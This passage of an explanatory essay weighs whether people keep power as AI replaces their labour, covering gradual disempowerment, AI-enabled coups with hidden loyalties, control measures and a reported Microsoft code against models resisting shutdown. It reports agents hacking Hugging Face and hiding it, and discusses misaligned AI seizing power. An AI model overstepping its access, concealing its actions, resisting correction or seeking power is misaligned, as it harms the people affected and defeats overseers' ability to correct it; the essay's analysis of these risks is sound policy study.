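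The table treats each input separately, but all four could weaken together. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
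3. If AI takes over the work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and AI would help them do it more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company that gains wealth from automation can spend it on lobbying for rules that favour more automation.
6. People could end up unable to influence what happens to them, and perhaps unable to obtain what they need to live.

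Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has given them reason to educate people and extend political rights. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work, and a general strike stops half of that work for a month. The government loses 40% of that month's revenue. If AI later does most of the work and only 5% of revenue comes from people's work, the same strike costs the government 2.5%. The government then has much less reason to fear a strike, even though people still have the right to strike.

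Competition pushes companies and countries to replace people with AI, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect rules that require oversight or stop AI from owning assets to serve mostly as "stopgaps". Companies also have more to gain from evading such rules when compliance is expensive.

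They also warn that a remedy can shift the burden from one institution to another. If people lose their wages and the state pays them an income from taxes on AI, they no longer depend on employers but depend more on the state, at a time when the state needs them less.

### The case against gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that even if nobody earns a wage, some people will own companies and land and receive the income from AI's work. It also argues that competition gives these owners no reason to transfer ownership to AI, because they can let AI run a business they still own. Heads of state and company leaders would also keep their formal powers, and could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose them. Davidson therefore thinks that a few people gaining extreme power is much more likely than everybody losing it, unless AI is misaligned,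 pursuing goals its users and developers don't want.

This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power. But if a few owners control everything, a nurse who owns no shares has no more influence than she would if AI were in control, except that she could hope to persuade the owners.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be good for people, and that society could use AI to help deal with gradual problems as they appear. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that aligned AI may not solve the problem, because the most capable systems will probably come from a powerful company or government and may serve that institution instead of the person who needs help. Kulveit also says that people in these debates expect the state to fix the economy, culture to fix the state, and economic or political reform to fix culture,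 although AI reduces the need for people in all three.

Several papers from 2026 disagree about how much control formal authority gives people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change goals, rules and who is in charge. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. By this test, an insurer that lets software decide every claim has kept control as long as its managers can change the software's instructions and would know when to.

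*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that this ability can disappear while the authority remains. Each time an institution bypasses its people, they get worse at exercising judgement. They may eventually lack the expertise to contest AI decisions, even if they keep their votes and titles. The loss of routine work for junior staff is one way this could start, although nobody has shown that it has left any institution's people without that expertise.

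People might also resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, but hardly any that slows it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. They also assume a similar path everywhere, although Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions. Jedlička notes that workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which could help them organise.

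One of Jedlička's examples is the Hollywood writers' union, which went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. The strike is evidence that people can resist, but it fits the account of Kulveit and colleagues equally well, because the studios still needed writers. Employers had less need of the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived.

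### Coups and the people they need

A deliberate seizure of power would test human cooperation more suddenly. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this restraint. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

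If a plot needs 100 people and each is 95% likely to go along, the chance that all 100 do is 0.6%. If AI reduces the number needed to 10, the chance rises to 60%. These figures assume that people decide independently and that the plot needs every one of them. In practice, soldiers watch one another, so obedience or refusal can spread quickly. Even so, replacing people with AI helps a plotter if the AI obeys.

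Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could train hidden loyalties into systems that others later use. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, weapons design or hacking. They consider the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and they think established democracies are also at risk. Their remedies include auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the most capable ones among several institutions.

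A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup plotter would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it.

This argument leads to a narrower conclusion than the one about gradual disempowerment. A country wouldn't have to keep people in every job, only enough of them in the police, the armed forces and the offices that control AI systems to prevent any small group from acting without their help. These people would meet the fourth condition well, because a plotter would find it hard to replace thousands of soldiers in secret. However, a government could replace them openly over ten years and describe this as modernisation.

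### Control through ordinary policy

Narayanan and Kapoor are much more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies and institutions adopt a technology much more slowly than researchers improve it. They think people and organisations would stay in charge, and more and more jobs would consist of controlling AI.

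In *AI as Normal Technology*, control includes audits, monitoring, fail-safes, automatic circuit breakers and limiting a system's access to what its task requires, as well as a person approving each decision. For example, an insurer could set its software to stop issuing denials and wait for a manager if the number of denials doubled in a day. The software would stop even if nobody had been paying attention. The essay also opposes policies that confine AI to a few trusted organisations, because these concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of them fails.

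Companies have their own reason to keep AI under control, since a system that behaves badly can destroy a business. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding. But a wrongful insurance denial may put little pressure on the insurer, because it is less visible than a car accident and may look like any other letter.

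The essay's timescale now looks too long for some kinds of work. AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and users of Anthropic's coding agent accept nearly all of its requests for approval, so many jobs controlling AI may involve little actual control. Change is slower where mistakes can kill people or the law requires a professional. The blogger oliviahelens accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the authors may be roughly right about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

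Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict AI's effects on society, so institutions will have to react nimbly. The essay and *Gradual Disempowerment* differ mainly on whether institutions will still want to react on people's behalf once they need people less.

### Can a law protect people whom the economy no longer needs?

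Laws already protect many people whose work the economy doesn't need. The American government spends more on Social Security, its public pension system, than on defence, although most of the recipients have retired. They vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to claim pensions themselves. This is encouraging, but the workers who pay for those pensions are still necessary. If labour's share of income fell towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position.

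Countries that live off oil are a closer comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses these countries to argue that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It exaggerates in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia has used its oil money to give many citizens jobs and subsidies but holds no national elections, which suggests that people can live comfortably with very little political power.

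Norway's history suggests that it matters whether democracy comes before oil wealth. Norway was already a democracy when drillers found a large oil field off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one. Its people had parties, courts and a free press to defend their share of the money. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run the country, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

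Even if a law letting people overrule AI survives, it may protect only a formality. In Britain, no bill becomes law without the monarch's assent, which makes the monarch a human-held bottleneck on all legislation. But no monarch has refused assent since 1708. One who refused today would provoke a crisis and probably lose, so the power gives the monarch almost no control over legislation. People could likewise keep a legal right to overrule AI but never dare to use it.

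However, the history of the monarchy also supports Jedlička. Kings noticed they were losing power, and some fought to keep it. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled the country in 1688. If people have as much to lose as those kings did, they may notice and fight too, and many of them can still vote.

International competition would put pressure on countries to repeal any protective law. Suppose a country requires human approval for so many decisions that its economy grows by 4% a year, while a similar country without the requirement grows by 5%. Its economy would be 1% smaller than the other country's after one year and 17% smaller after 20, and its army may be weaker too. The country might keep the law anyway, as many countries keep expensive labour protections, but the argument for repeal would get stronger every year.

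A rule that managers must be able to suspend the software would face much less of this pressure. It costs very little on days when nobody suspends anything, so companies have little reason to lobby against it, whereas a rule that a physician must read every file costs money every day. The law can probably preserve a power to stop AI for longer than it can preserve a human role in every decision, though either would depend on people keeping enough political power to defend it.

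### The costs of keeping bottlenecks on purpose

Keeping a bottleneck on purpose also delays the benefits of AI. Suppose a medical AI would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a rule delays it by three years. During the delay, 3,000 people would die whom the AI would have saved. The rule would still reduce the expected number of deaths if it lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by more than 0.03 percentage points. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so people who disagree about the risk will disagree about the rule. A rule that only adds a signature can cause the same delay without reducing the risk if people sign without reviewing anything.

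Teece's argument about complementary assets implies that incumbents can also profit from rules that require human review. If a physician-review rule raised physicians' fees, physicians would have a reason to defend it whether or not it helped patients. An insurer that could afford many reviewers might also welcome the rule if it kept out smaller competitors.

The most serious drawback of reserving the most capable AI for a few careful owners may be that the wrong people end up with the power to switch it off. If the law allows only three companies to run such AI, each can switch off its own systems, but the public doesn't gain that power. The companies' leaders could use it to stop a dangerous system, or to threaten a government that relies on the system to run its hospitals. Such a law could therefore reduce the risk from AI but increase the risk that its owners abuse their power.

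### Proposals for stronger levers

Microsoft wants to train its models to accept human control. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) describes a draft, published on 14 September, that requires the company's own models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to count any violation of the code as a failure. The last rule addresses the danger that an AI will do something harmful to finish its task. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning.

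Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft has drafted a 37-page code meant to guide models from 2027 onwards. Microsoft asked for public comments on the draft over six weeks and plans to use the code in training. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that control had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

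If the training works, the code would remove one obstacle to stopping an AI, which is the AI's own resistance. Someone would still have to know when to stop the system and be able to do so without too much disruption. Suppose an insurer's software decides 800 claims a day, and the insurer has kept only enough physicians to decide 80. Suspending the software for five working days would leave 3,600 patients waiting for an answer, so a manager might hesitate even if she suspected a serious fault. The insurer could keep suspension realistic by retaining more staff and practising for it. Four one-day rehearsals a year would interrupt the software on less than 2% of working days.

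Requiring a model to accept every correction could also make a coup easier. A model can accept shutdown and still refuse to help overthrow a government, because a model that is switched off can't help. But if it must also accept any retraining, whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. It might be safer to let any one of several people stop a system, but require many of them, from different institutions, to agree before anyone changes what it will refuse to do.

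Another proposal, from Kulveit and colleagues, is to restrict AI's ownership of assets, as Ohio's bill would. Microsoft's draft likewise rejects legal personhood for AI. If Davidson is right that owners have no competitive reason to give their property to AI, such a limit would have very little downside. It would stop an AI from building up its own wealth, but an owner could still let the AI make every decision.

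*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposite view and defends companies set up for AI agents, which it calls "A-corps". It argues that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, that governments can redistribute them to people who lose their jobs, and that people can still vote and regulate AI. This defence depends on people keeping the political power that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

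Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring human influence directly, such as by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. This could warn people while they still had votes, jobs and courts to act with. A government could collect the corporate figures fairly cheaply by requiring large companies to report them, but a company that wanted to look well supervised could count a decision as human whenever a person had signed it, even if AI had made it.
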